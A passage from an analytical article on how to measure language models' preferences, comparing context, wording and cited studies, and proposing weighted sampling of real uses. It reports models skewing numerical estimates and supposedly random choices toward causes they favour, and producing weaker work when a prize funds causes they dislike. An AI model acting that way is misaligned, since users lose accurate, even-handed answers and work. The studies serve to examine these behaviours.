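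Adding paraphrases makes the first term more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the second, because every version in the panel has the same context and therefore the same bias.

### A change of values, or a guess about the reader?

Claude ranked outcomes that involved owing money higher when it was writing a Reddit post. The task may have changed what Claude favours, or Claude may have been choosing material for its readers, since a debt makes a better story than a windfall. In the second case, the higher ranking wouldn't show that Claude prefers owing money.

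*LLMs Contain Multitudes* doesn't try to separate these explanations, and argues that the answers depend on context whatever the cause. That is enough to predict what the model will write, but not to tell whether it has stable values, because a model with fixed values could still make different choices for different readers. One could test this by asking the model, within each task, which outcome it prefers and which its readers would prefer. If only the second answer changed with the task, the original shifts would look like guesses about what readers prefer.

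The study was also limited to English prompts, and its contexts didn't include legal, medical or research writing. The comparison with paraphrasing and temperature used a single model.

### Who is asking?

Preferences can shift a lot even when the task stays the same. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which only the introduction to the question changed. The models chose between two situations. In one, Anthropic changed the model's circumstances in a way Mythos Preview had suggested in interviews, such as letting it end some conversations. In the other, the model gave a user minor help, such as saving them several hours of work. The table shows how often each model chose the change.

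| Introduction to the question | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team" | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| A note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(One paragraph of the card swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview. The order here follows the paragraph before it and the figures for the other models.)

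Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer to the same question. Pooling those 30 versions would have given a very stable result, but readers could not have inferred anything from that stability about the 24-point difference between the first two rows.

The note about training is leading because it suggests that the model's first answer will be too low. The mention of the welfare team is less leading, though it may still hint at what the questioner hopes to hear. The three models stay in the same order in every row, so comparisons between models may depend less on context than the percentages do.

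In the same report, Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's preferences among 3,600 tasks, such as interpreting a dog's blood tests or writing a villanelle. It gave the model pairs of tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred, then repeated this with other instructions. Most of the resulting rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was the ranking produced by asking which task was most helpful, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the standard ranking. That is a different question from which task the model prefers, so the lower correlation doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent.

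The higher figures may be partly due to the harmful tasks on the list. Requests for help with harassment or sabotage came last in the standard ranking, and if they also came last under the other instructions, they would raise the correlation however the other tasks ranked. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed two earlier versions of the model, looked at harmless tasks separately and found that the model's reported preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. For example, the model reported a preference for creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

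### Do the preferences predict behaviour?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by the usual standard these preferences were very coherent.

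The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and an otherwise identical prompt offered one from the bottom third. Three model judges compared the two pieces of writing in both orders, without seeing what the prompts had offered. The researchers compared other pairs of prompts in the same way.

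| First prompt compared with second prompt | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for a special effort, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the high-ranked outcome. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

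Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of preferences that motivate a model. Their result supports this for writing tasks with prizes, but a person could pass or fail the same test for other reasons. A conscientious translator does equally good work for two charities while preferring one of them, and may not believe the sponsor is real. The models also did worse work when the prize would fund harmful causes, so they weren't ignoring what the competition would fund. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

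*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that preferences can affect what a model selects. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked the models to choose between two activities at random. For the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, these choices correlated with the stated preferences. The correlation remained when the models had a tool they could have used to choose randomly.

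In another test, the user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. An estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Most models' estimates depended on which side benefited the good cause. The experimenters inferred the models' values from the estimates themselves, so the activity test is better evidence that a preference measured in one setting can predict behaviour in another.

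In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which seems to conflict with the results of the writing competition. The results may differ because completing the transfer directly benefits the recipient, whereas a good essay only improves the chance that an unseen sponsor will pay. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values in every context.

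Preferences can also change between one-off choices and strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. The environment had a high weight for every model in one-off choices but a much lower one in the games, where the partner's payoff also counted for less. Pooling more versions of the one-off choices wouldn't have revealed this difference.

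### Drawing a panel from real uses

A panel meant to represent real use has to start from a list of real uses, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. The five contexts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* are plausible, but the researchers picked them by hand. Anthropic came closer to a frame when it based 3,170 of its 3,600 tasks on clusters of real conversations. However, those tasks were the options the model chose between, not settings in which it made other choices.

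To build a panel for a particular preference, a developer would need to find the conversations in which that preference affects the answer. Hardly anyone asks a model to trade lives in one country against lives in another, but many people ask for a summary of the week's news, in which the model has to put one country's disaster before another's.

Important uses may be rare, so a sensible sample will include more of them than their share of traffic. The weights then have to correct for this. Suppose a developer draws 100 coding conversations and 100 medical ones from a system where only 2% of conversations are medical. If the model picks the cautious option in 30% of the coding conversations and 80% of the medical ones, the unweighted average is 55%. The average over actual use is

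0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 80% = 31%.

This predicts what a typical user will get. A developer who is mainly worried about patients should look at the 80% instead.

The number of contexts matters more than the number of paraphrases if answers vary more between tasks than between wordings. Suppose a developer draws K contexts at random, in proportion to use, and makes N calls in total, each with a new wording. If κ² is the variance between contexts, the earlier formula for the variance of a pooled answer becomes

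κ² / K + (τ² + σ²) / N,

where τ² is now the variance between wordings within a context, and σ² is the sampling variance as before. Take κ² = 0.04, τ² = 0.01, σ² = 0.15 and 40 calls. One context gives a variance of 0.044, five give 0.012 and twenty give 0.006.

The developer also needs to test the pooled preference in contexts that were not used to estimate it. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on held-out pairs of outcomes, as did Zhou and Ackerman, but those pairs appeared in the same kind of question as the rest. A harder test would fit one set of utilities to four of the five contexts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* and use it to predict choices in the fifth. If the predictions were nearly as accurate as those for held-out pairs in the original four, the pooled ranking would have carried over to the new context. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could run this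 test without querying a model again.

How demanding the test is depends on which context is held out. A school essay resembles a news article, so predicting one from the other is fairly easy, while the Reddit post would be the hardest of the five to predict. The test should also use the kind of decision the system will make. A ranking of charities that predicts which one a model recommends may be adequate for an advice service, even if the model writes equally good appeals for every charity.
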